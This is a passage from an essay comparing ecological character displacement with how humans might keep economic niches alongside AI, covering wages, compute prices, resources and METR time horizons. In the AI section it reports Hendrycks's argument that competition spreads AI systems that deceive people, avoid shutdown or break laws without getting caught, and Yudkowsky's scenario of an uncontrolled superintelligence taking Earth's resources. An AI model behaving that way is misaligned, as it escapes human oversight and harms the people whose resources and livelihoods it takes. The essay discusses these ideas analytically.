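Displacement may also be harder to see in plants, because a change in root depth or in the form of nitrogen a plant absorbs is less obvious than a larger beak. Plants with a history of growing beside a competitor often suffer less from it than plants that are new to it. Studies that show this often do not identify the trait responsible, so reviews of character displacement tend to leave them out. Some of these studies may include unrecognized cases of divergence. In others, the plants may simply have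 become better competitors, as the Californian grass *Vulpia* did.

### Family trees of Caribbean lizards

Comparative studies avoid some of the bias in published cases by examining all the suitable species in a group, whether or not they look displaced. An early example used the family tree of anole lizards in the Lesser Antilles, a chain of small Caribbean islands. Many of these islands have either one medium-sized anole species or two species, one large and one small.

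In work published in 1990 and 1992, Losos found that the small anole species belonged to one branch of the evolutionary tree and the large species to another. If the size difference had evolved separately on each island, a large anole should often be more closely related to the small one on its island than to large anoles on other islands. The simplest explanation is that the difference evolved once, and that islands with two species then received one from each branch. The stickleback pairs, by contrast, evolved separately several times.

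The anoles thus seem to be an example of species sorting, but competition may still have created the difference in size. According to Anderson and Matute, Losos estimated with low confidence that the original split in size coincided with the change from one-species to two-species islands. Perhaps two ancestral anoles diverged because they competed, and their descendants could then live together wherever they met.

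### Older pairs of birds

Larger studies often compare sister species, which are each other's closest living relatives. Researchers use differences in DNA to estimate how long ago each pair separated, because species tend to become less alike over time even if they never meet.

For example, suppose the beaks of any two sister species grow apart by half a millimetre every million years. Pairs that live apart split two million years ago on average, so their beaks differ by 1 millimetre. Pairs that live together are 2.3 times older, perhaps because a species needs time to spread into its relative's range, so their beaks differ by 2.3 millimetres. Living together would appear to have more than doubled the difference, even though the extra difference is due entirely to age.

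Tobias, Cornwallis and colleagues (2014), in *Species coexistence and the dynamics of phenotypic evolution in adaptive radiation*, found this problem in the ovenbirds, a large family of insect-eating birds in Central and South America. They compared 350 lineages, most of them species, with their closest relatives in the same area and their closest relatives elsewhere. The relatives that lived together differed more in their beaks, legs and songs, but they were also 2.3 times older on average. After allowing for age, they found that living together had no detectable effect on beaks or legs, and that songs were more alike than those of relatives that lived apart.

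Competition may have caused the songs to converge. Ovenbirds defend territories, and a bird whose song another species also understands can warn off rivals of both species. The competitors would then have become more similar in song, though not in how they feed.

The researchers repeated the analysis for pairs less than six million years old, in case displacement happens soon after species meet and later changes conceal it. They again found no extra divergence, but relatively few young pairs shared much of their range, so the test was weakest where displacement should have been easiest to see. Tobias and colleagues acknowledged that their method could miss individual cases. They suggested that displacement is mostly confined to species that meet early, and is rare among the older continental groups that make up much of the world's diversity. Most of the convincing cases at that time came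 from lakes and islands.

The ovenbird result is strong evidence that competition does not have a large average effect on beaks and legs. It is weaker evidence for sorting, since older pairs might live together because they have become different enough or only because they have had more time to spread.

### Simulating the two histories

Anderson and the biologist Jason Weir developed a way to compare sorting and displacement directly. They simulate each process for species pairs of the same ages as the real pairs, then calculate which process makes the observed differences between species more probable.

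In the sorting model, species diverge while they live apart, and some pairs then meet. Pairs that differ more are more likely to live together, and pairs that fail to do so go back to living apart. In the displacement model, pairs come to live together after varying lengths of time, however similar they are, and selection then makes them diverge further.

Sorting and displacement both make the pairs that live together more different on average, but sorting can only filter differences that already exist. Suppose the beaks of species separated for two million years differ by up to 3 millimetres. Sorting might let mainly the pairs that differ by 2 or 3 millimetres live together, which would leave mostly similar pairs living apart. Displacement could produce a difference of 5 millimetres in pairs of that age, which sorting could not, and it would not have to change the pairs living apart. The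 method needs pairs of many ages to detect such patterns.

*Character displacement drives trait divergence in a continental fauna* (Anderson and Weir, 2021) applied these models to the bill shapes of birds in the Americas. Displacement explained the data much better than sorting did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ovenbird study. Tobias and colleagues tested whether ovenbirds that live together differ more than their evolutionary age would predict, whereas Anderson and Weir compared two explanations for larger differences across a wider range of birds. Displacement can explain such differences better than sorting does without being common in every family.

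Sorting requires species to become different while they live apart. Anderson and Weir, in *The role of divergent ecological adaptation during allopatric speciation in vertebrates* (2022), tested how often selection pushes separated species in different directions. They used 15 datasets on traits such as body size, limb length and preferred climate in birds, mammals and amphibians. Only 38 of 130 analyses clearly favoured a model in which some pairs were adapting to different conditions. Even in those 38, the median estimate was that about 10% of pairs were doing so. Most separated pairs seemed to be evolving under similar pressures, as two bird species might in similar forests on different mountains.

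Sorting could cause a shortage of very different pairs among species that still live apart, because the most different pairs would have gone on to live together. However, Anderson and Matute report virtually no support in the 2022 data for the statistical pattern that sorting should produce.

The broadest support for sorting comes from a 2018 study by Jay McEntee and colleagues of body mass in sister species of birds worldwide. They estimated that body mass changes in occasional bursts rather than gradually, and that most bursts happened before the species came to live together. If so, competition after the species met could not have caused those earlier bursts.

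Anderson and Matute raise two problems with this result. First, the model assumed that short waits before a burst are more likely than long ones, which could make bursts seem earlier than they were. If the average wait were five million years, for example, the model would make a burst in the first million years almost three times as likely as one in the sixth. Second, large bursts occurred in only a small share of pairs, and these might be the same few pairs that already lived together.

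### Birds on tropical mountains

Reijenga, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling the historical routes to community assembly in the global epicentre of biodiversity*, studied 165 pairs of sister species in the mountains of Central and South America. Many birds there live only within a narrow band of heights, and related species often replace each other further up the slope. The researchers sorted the pairs into five groups:

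| Where the two species live | Range of heights | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On separate mountains | Overlapping | 58% |
| On separate mountains | Different | 8% |
| On the same slope | Overlapping | 18% |
| On the same slope | Different there, overlapping elsewhere | 10% |
| On the same slope | Different everywhere | 7% |

The researchers assumed that every pair of species began on separate mountains at overlapping heights. Under sorting, the species move to different heights while still apart and then come to share a slope. Under displacement, they move to different heights when they meet. They may also come to share a slope without changing height. The researchers used the ages of the pairs in each group to estimate how often pairs move from one group to another, then simulated the histories that could have led to the present pattern.

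Based on the simulations, displacement explained about 81% of the pairs that live at different heights on the same slope (95% interval 66% to 96%), and sorting explained the other 19%. Only the last two rows of the table, about 28 pairs, fall into this group, so displacement accounted for about 23 pairs, or 14% of the 165. The pairs that share both a slope and a range of heights had mostly kept their original heights, perhaps because they differed in some other way, such as diet.

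The study concerns where birds live, not how their bodies evolved. A species could disappear from the lower part of a mountain because a rival outcompetes it there, without any change in the birds that survive higher up. This niche shift would count as displacement in the model, but not as character displacement. Displacement was also infrequent. For each pair living apart at overlapping elevations, Reijenga and colleagues estimated a rate of about 0.08 per million years, or once every 12 or 13 million years.

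Anderson and Matute reviewed these studies in 2025 and described the evidence as mixed and somewhat dependent on the method. They see little sign that sorting is the main cause of ecological differences between species that live together, but they regard the mountain birds as evidence that it contributes enough to matter. Their judgement relies partly on Anderson's own models. Few direct tests consider both processes, and most of those involve birds, so the balance could be different in plants or insects.

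### Meetings that leave no trace

Both kinds of survey suffer from survivorship bias because they miss encounters that eliminated one species. Published cases and statistical models both require two surviving species to compare, and the mountain-bird model has no group for pairs in which one species died out.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that similar species meet 100 times. The table shows two sets of imaginary outcomes.

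| Outcome of 100 meetings | Mostly failures | Mostly successes |
|---|---|---|
| One species dies out | 80 | 5 |
| The two merge by interbreeding | 10 | 5 |
| Both survive because they already differed enough | 2 | 18 |
| Both survive because they diverged | 8 | 72 |

In the first column, 10 pairs survive, and eight of them diverged after meeting. In the second, 90 pairs survive, and 72 of them diverged. A biologist who studied only the survivors would attribute 80% of them to displacement in both cases, even though a species that met a similar competitor had an 8% chance of surviving through divergence in the first column and a 72% chance in the second. The 81% from the mountain birds is also a share of surviving pairs, so their chance of surviving through divergence could have been high or low.

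Some failures leave genetic evidence. One lake had four species of whitefish until one recently died out, and a substantial part of its genome survives in the other three. Two lineages of ravens in North America have merged into one. But a lost species leaves such evidence only if it interbred with the survivors, so a species that simply starved because a competitor ate its food would leave none in the competitor's DNA.

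Groups of related species can also show indirect signs of past mergers. In fruit flies, butterflies and moths, and toads, hybrids seem to have become less viable or fertile faster when their parent species live together. Selection against mating with another species would not usually explain this, because it should make animals choosier where the two species live together, not make their hybrids less healthy or fertile. One explanation is that pairs with healthy hybrids merged, leaving only the pairs whose hybrids did badly. Anderson and Matute suspect such mergers are nearly universal.

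It is also unclear when two species that have met have failed to coexist. They may occupy neighbouring areas for a long time, each keeping the other out, until one changes enough for their ranges to overlap. A survey done before then would count them as living apart.

Theory suggests that divergence is most likely when competitors start out moderately different. If they already differ greatly, competition is too weak to push them further apart. If they are almost identical, the weaker one may die out before selection has much effect. Almost identical species, which most need to diverge, may therefore have the least chance of doing so, and they are also the most likely to be missing from the surveys.

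To measure the chance of escaping extinction, biologists would have to follow many pairs of competing species from their first contact and record which species die out. Tyerman and colleagues could do this with bacteria because they set up every culture themselves. In the wild, biologists could come closest by studying a species that people have introduced to many places on known dates, like the brown anole in Florida, as long as they also count the places where the native species dies out.

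## What AI might leave to humans

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines would do to people what stronger species do to weaker ones. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes Moravec's claim that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec's example was South America, where most of the native pouched mammals disappeared after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He expected that robot industries in a completely free market would compete with each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

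Bluegills, green anoles and medium ground finches all lost food or space to a stronger competitor and survived by using other food or space, though nobody knows how often the weaker species dies out instead. Being the stronger competitor decides the outcome only where the two species depend on the same things.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) made the argument in evolutionary terms. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, developers carry features of one system over to the next, and some systems spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to spread the systems that do the most work for the least money, along with any that are good at deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Companies would hand over more and more decisions to AI because any that refused would lose to their competitors.

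Hendrycks also compares AI with people directly, and concludes that AI will probably outperform them at essentially every task. He points out that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so a mind running at that speed would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking every second. A program can also copy itself perfectly, while a new person takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing. If Hendrycks is right, people cannot escape competition by finding tasks they do better, and will need tasks or resources that AI leaves to them for some other reason.

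### Tasks and resources

No published study appears to apply character displacement by name to humans and AI, so the comparison is an inference from the biology, though some writers have used related ideas. *The Limits to AIs*, a commentary, attributes the disappearance of other human species to their overlap with our niche, and notes that chimpanzees never competed with us directly. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, notes that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and its author hopes that people will keep a niche too. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive indicators of risk from ecological models. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes a governed mutualism in which humans and AI specialise.

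For an animal, finding food and making a living are the same thing. The human niche has two parts, paid tasks and physical resources, and a person can lose one while keeping the other. A pensioner no longer has paid work but still has food and housing, while someone with a job can lose both if their price rises above the wage. AI could therefore take every paid task without anyone going hungry, or make people destitute even though they all still had jobs.

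### What comparative advantage guarantees

A person can be worse than an AI at every task and still have paid work because of comparative advantage, which means giving up less than others do to produce the same thing. Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose one unit of computing power lets an AI produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in an hour. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for medicine produces $1,000 less.

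Suppose also that the doctor could produce only $50 an hour as an engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in an hour. If they swap, they produce $1,050. The AI gives up $2 of engineering for every dollar of medicine it provides, while the doctor gives up 25 cents.

Smith says the argument holds only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. If computing power were unlimited, AI could both do the engineering and see the patients. Smith thinks computing power is the most likely limit, because AI needs it and human brains do not.

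The example shows who should do which job, but not what the doctor will earn. That depends on the price of computing power. An AI needs only a fifth of a unit to match the doctor's hour, so the doctor cannot charge more than a fifth of a unit costs:

highest hourly wage = price of one unit × (person's output per hour / AI's output per unit)

The doctor also cannot charge more than the $200 that the appointment is worth.

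| Price of one unit of computing power | Cost of matching the doctor's hour | Most the doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 |

The doctor's comparative advantage is the same in every row, because the AI is still five times as productive as the doctor in medicine and 40 times as productive in engineering. Yet the most the doctor can earn falls from $200 to $2. If the cost of having AI do an hour of a person's work drops from $20 to $2, the most that person can charge for the hour also drops to $2, unless buyers prefer a human. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on.

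A fall in wages from $20 an hour to $2 would matter less if everything else became ten times cheaper too. AI might well make software, legal advice or manufactured goods that much cheaper, but it cannot make more land. Suppose a worker spent half of the $20 on things AI can make cheaply and half on housing, food and power. If only the first half became ten times cheaper, the same purchases would cost $11, but an hour's work would pay only $2.

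Smith answers the objection that AI will become too cheap for any of this to help. More AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. That may happen, but it does not follow from comparative advantage. The price of computing power will rise only if valuable new uses for it appear faster than companies can build more of it. Whenever the price is well above the cost of building and running another data centre, companies have a reason to build one. Smith argues more convincingly that chip factories are hard to expand. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a new one doubles every four years.

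### Whether computing power stays scarce

The economist Luis Garicano makes this race between computing power and its uses explicit in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in which people and AI solve problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to someone more knowledgeable. The result depends on whether there is more computing power than problems to use it on, and on whether AI can work without a person.

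| Computing power | Can AI work alone? | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Everyone has work, and people earn money by saving computing time |
| Plentiful | Yes | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Plentiful | No | Everyone has work, all income goes to labour, and wages become more equal |

In the middle row, people who know more than the AI still handle the problems it fails to solve, but fewer such problems remain each time it improves. The income goes mainly to whoever owns the problems, such as a company with patients to treat or buildings to design.

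Garicano then assumes that businesses can create new problems for AI to work on. Each new problem has a cost, because somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and take responsibility for it. If this cost is less than the value AI produces on the problem, businesses keep creating more until computing power is scarce again. People therefore become "horses" only if AI works alone, there is more computing power than problems to use it on, and new problems cost a lot to create.

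In the model, people still have jobs, but Garicano's result is only that their wage stays above zero, which may not be enough to live on. Suppose that a solved problem is worth $100 and AI working alone solves 80% of them, for an average of $80. If a new problem costs $30 to create, competition sets the price of a unit of computing power, the amount AI needs to work on one problem alone, at $50. Now suppose a worker can solve half the problems alone and takes the rest to an AI. If each question uses a fifth of a unit, the worker needs a tenth of a unit per problem on average and can earn the value of the nine tenths saved, or $45. If a new problem instead costs $70 to create, a unit of computing power is worth $10 and the worker earns $9.

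As Smith summarises it, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* finds that machines make human labour more valuable as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do, and wages can rise enormously. When machines take over the last of those tasks, wages fall suddenly, though not to zero. Shortages of land and energy could then push them down further, while new inventions could push them up. In this model, even a tiny niche is worth a great deal if AI never enters it.

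### Gaps that exist now

Today's AI still has weaknesses that leave work for people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

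These results suggest that benchmark scores don't reliably show how much of a job AI can take over, but the results are poor evidence that the rest of the job is safe. Two Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and nothing in the other results suggests a permanent obstacle. A gap in ability protects a worker only until a developer closes it. One test of whether a niche has more lasting protection is whether anybody would still pay a person to do the task if AI did it equally well.

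Radiology shows how difficult it can be to tell whether people keep a job because AI lacks the ability or for some other reason. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were outperforming radiologists on some benchmarks. In 2025, Garicano reported that demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. He says a person remains involved because real scans vary more than test sets do, which leaves a gap in AI's ability, and because somebody has to be liable for mistakes, which would be true even if the AI were perfect.

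Switching tasks also protects people from AI less than switching foods protects a species from a competitor. Bluegills can take refuge in open water because green sunfish hunt best among plants. AI doesn't obviously face such a trade-off between tasks. The same chips can do engineering in the morning and medicine in the afternoon, and a developer can copy a new skill to every machine at once. If millions of people move into one kind of work, their combined wages become a reason to automate it, so AI can follow them there, like a rival species that evolves in the same direction. A chip still can't do two jobs at the same moment, but this limit protects people only while chips are scarce.

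### Work that people want a person to do

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people might still have paid tasks after AI outperformed them at everything. One is comparative advantage. Buyers may also prefer a human, and some tasks seem to call for a human's moral judgement.

Chess is the usual example of a preference for humans. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human player, but people still watch other people play. Some buyers want a suit or a table because someone made it by hand. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel what suffering is like, and a machine that only recognises suffering would not be a substitute.

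A preference of this kind raises the wage ceiling by an amount that does not depend on the price of AI. If a client will pay $30 more for an hour with a person, the person can charge up to $50 when AI costs $20, and up to $32 when it costs $2. Susskind himself objects that tastes change. Few patients would insist on a human diagnosis if the AI's were much more likely to save them, and some people may come to prefer what machines make. The preference is therefore most likely to last where buyers specifically want a human, as in sport, and least likely to last where they mainly want a result.

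The other difficulty is how many people such work could support. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagined that almost everyone might end up working to amuse other people, while robots ran the farms and factories. Entertainers can buy food today because many of their customers earn money in industries that produce necessities. Robots don't buy entertainment, so as they replace those customers at work, less money reaches the entertainers. Entertainers could keep paying one another, but they would still need money from outside the group to buy food.

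Moravec saw that the owners of the robots would still have money to spend. He compared this to feudal times, when a few craftsmen prospered by selling to the gentry and more people lived less well by trading among themselves. In ecological terms, the owners' spending would set the carrying capacity of the craftsmen's niche, meaning the number of people who could live by selling to the owners. That number could be small, as in chess, where millions of fans can watch the same few players.

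Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to decide, for example when a court sends someone to prison. Whether these limits last as AI improves depends on why we want a human to decide. A good enough AI removes the reason for human judges if we want them because they make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better, but not if we think that only a person can answer for the decision or that people deserve to be judged by other people.

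Law can turn a preference or a moral belief into a rule that keeps AI out of work it could do, even if AI is cheaper and better. Neither comparative advantage nor a modest preference can do that. But a rule that a person must approve each decision may protect very few jobs, because one person could approve hundreds of decisions that AI has prepared. Hendrycks expects companies to check AI's output carefully at first, then stop checking after months without a correction. Countries with such rules may also have higher costs than countries without them.

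### Competition for land and energy

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this did not save them from being replaced by cars. According to Smith, the city land used for stables and the human effort of looking after horses were scarce, and both became more valuable in other uses. Among the resources that people and AI share, Smith worries most about energy. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel, electricity or even food.

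This can happen without anyone intending harm. Smith cites farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, the resources went to distant buyers who could pay more. Suppose a person earns $20 a day and spends $12 of it on food, housing and heating. If data centres bid up the price of land and power until those necessities cost $25, the person can no longer live on the same wage.

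When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he emphasized this danger more than job losses and recommended laws to stop AI from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws would protect both parts of the human niche by reserving resources for people and by keeping computing power scarce, which keeps the wage ceiling high. But they would also leave people with less of what the extra AI could have produced, including medicines and cheaper goods.

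People and machines differ in what they need. Scientific American points out that machines have no use for oxygen or organic food. Moravec expected automated factories to move to cheap sites that people find too hot, too cold, too dry, too poisonous or too far underground. Such separation would lower the competition coefficient, much as a different habitat did for the bluegills. The coefficient might not fall to zero, because the sunlight that falls on a field can grow wheat or power a data centre.

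### Whether AI would leave Earth alone

In the cases discussed so far, AI belongs to people who buy resources in a market. A separate dispute is about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) that people no longer control. Some optimists argue that it would have no reason to take Earth's resources, because the rest of the solar system has so much more.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies by comparing Earth's sunlight to a small gift from a billionaire. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is not a reason to do it. An AI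 that cared about people could keep all of us alive on 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, but an AI that did not care would gain slightly by taking that power too.

Trading labour for sunlight would save Earth only if people could use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky illustrates the gains from trade with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both and needs 26 hours of labour without trade, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. Both gain, but the calculation leaves out how much Freedonia could make if it took over Sylvania's land.

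*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the optimistic side with examples from biology. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, generally avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton. The essay mainly argues that greater power makes it easier to avoid a weaker group as well as to destroy it, so power alone does not make destruction more likely. An AI that needed energy might find a new source, or share existing ones to avoid a damaging fight.

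Power alone does not determine what an AI would do. But examples drawn from living species leave out those that people have already wiped out, just as surveys of coexisting species leave out failed encounters. The essay also concedes that people have harmed many rainforest species through indifference. People wanted the land those species lived on. Plankton have been safer mostly because people seldom want what they use, so the overlap between the two niches is again what matters. Even an AI that later moved most of its industry into space would first need mines, factories and power stations on Earth.

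The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is its assumption that some AI will both want almost unlimited energy and be free to take it. He supports the first part by pointing to what companies pay for. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, and he expects persistent systems to keep finding uses for more resources. His account of current incentives is plausible, but it also means that the outcome depends on what people choose to build.

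### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference between AI and a competing species is that people can, at least for now, decide what work AI does, whereas a finch cannot decide what its rival eats. People can also learn new work within their lifetimes, so they can shift to a new niche without the deaths that the shift on Daphne required. AI can also help the people it competes with. In the Lotka–Volterra model a rival only takes up places, whereas an AI that makes a worker more productive, or makes the worker's shopping cheaper, adds some. Where the help outweighs the harm, the competition coefficient is negative and the two are not really competitors.

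Ownership has no close equivalent among the finches either. Moravec pointed out that shareholders keep collecting dividends after machines replace the workers. He described a 1980s proposal by James Albus, a robotics specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself suggested taxing robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Under either plan, people could lose their entire paid niche and keep their physical one. Without such a plan, people who own nothing but their labour would be the most exposed.

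These arrangements depend on political power. Moravec expected the vote to be one of the few advantages people kept, and thought they would use it to protect their pensions. He also noted that communities that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away. Scientific American describes a harsher version of the problem, in which AI runs two imaginary states. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on its people and more on technology, and eventually grows strong enough to take over the first. The states could prevent this by making an agreement, which competing species cannot do.

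People also choose which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that this makes AI development more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders can select for docility, and so can buyers of AI, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AI "goes feral", reproducing without human supervision. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, the argument has continued in *PNAS*. A paper there on "Evolvable AI" disputed this view, and the researchers who wrote it have since replied to Boudry's commentary.

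The disagreement is largely about whether buyers would notice which traits they were selecting for. In Hendrycks's example, a company's AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" and outperforms a rival's AI that never breaks the law. Customers may not be able to tell these systems apart, whereas breeders can see whether a dog bites. Even an obedient, domesticated AI could still replace workers or bid up the price of land on its owner's behalf, just as cars displaced horses without having goals of their own.

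## How fast people would have to move

A declining species has to adapt before it dies out. People who lose work to AI can learn another job, but AI keeps improving while they learn. They have to start the new job early enough to make a living from it before AI takes it over too.

### When a move pays

Moving pays only if the new work stays uncontested for longer than the retraining takes plus the time needed to recover its cost:

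months uncontested > months of retraining + (cost of moving / extra earnings per month)

The cost includes fees and any pay the person gives up while studying. Extra earnings are the new wage minus what the person would have earned without moving.

A bookkeeper might spend two years and $40,000 retraining for a job that pays $1,000 a month more than the alternative. Recovering the $40,000 takes 40 months, so the new job has to stay free of competition from AI for 64 months from the start of retraining. If AI takes the job over after 35 months, the bookkeeper will have worked in it for 11 months and recovered $11,000. If that happens after 20 months, the bookkeeper will still be retraining.

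The time needed to recover the cost depends as much on what the bookkeeper would otherwise earn as on what the new job pays. If the old job disappears and there is no other, a new job at $3,000 a month recovers the cost in about 13 months. But a bookkeeper who waits for the old job to disappear starts the course later, when fewer uncontested months remain. If so many people retrain for the same job that the extra pay falls to $500 a month, recovery takes 80 months instead of 40.

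### How long a task AI can complete

The hardest quantity to estimate is how long a kind of work will stay uncontested. For work that AI cannot yet do, the best-known guide is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing.

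METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

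OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AI can therefore take over part of a job well before its horizon reaches the length of the job's typical task.

METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, when its series of models begins, and every 130.8 days since 2023. These are about 6.5 and 4.3 months, so seven and four months are convenient round figures for a slow and a fast case.

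If a job's tasks take people 32 times as long as the present horizon, AI reaches them after five doublings. That takes 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 20 months if it doubles every four. At the slower rate, someone who starts two years of retraining today would have 11 months in the job before AI could do its tasks. At the faster rate, AI could do them four months before the retraining ends.

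| Human time of the job's tasks, compared with AI's horizon | Doublings | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 32 times | 5 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 64 times | 6 | 42 months | 24 months |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 70 months | 40 months |
| 65,536 times | 16 | 112 months | 64 months |

The bookkeeper, who needs 64 months, would have to find work with tasks about 560 times as long as the present horizon in the slow case and 65,536 times as long in the fast one. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so this estimate uses 16 hours as the present horizon. The tasks would then take an expert about four and a half years of work in the slow case and about 500 years in the fast one. No job has tasks that take 500 years, so in the fast case difficulty alone would not protect any job long enough to repay the course.

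Long careers also consist mostly of short tasks. A tax adviser might work for 40 years without taking on a task longer than a week. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

### How far to trust the trend

The speed of the trend is better established than its present level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the end of an uncontested period by eight months in the slow case and five in the fast one.

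However, the same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress since 2023 may have come from models moving through that easier range.

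It cannot explain all of it, because models kept improving quickly on longer tasks. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had reached about 12 hours. But METR had so few tasks of that length that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

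### Work that the measure does not cover

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. The people it times are new to each project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on several measures, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

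The difference between benchmark results and real work could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models in September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's models could complete only about 12 minutes of its real work at that success rate.

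A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If OpenAI's figure is the better guide, a job that AI seems 20 or 35 months from being able to do is 40 or 70 months away at the same pace. Naam found that the pace on real work was slower too. He also answers critics who point out that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to use a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict when AI will be able to do nursing or teaching.

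Time horizons do not apply to work that people keep because buyers prefer a human or the law requires one. METR measures whether AI can complete a task, and something other than ability keeps AI out of these niches. A law that reserves sentencing for human judges would protect them equally well after the time horizon had doubled once or ten times. Voters and parliaments decide how long such a law lasts, so nobody can predict its repeal from a trend in AI.

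### What happened to people who had to move

Earlier layoffs suggest that moving can be costly. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer before losing their jobs in the early 1980s, when their firms were in trouble. Several years later, they were still earning about 25% less than if they had not lost their jobs.

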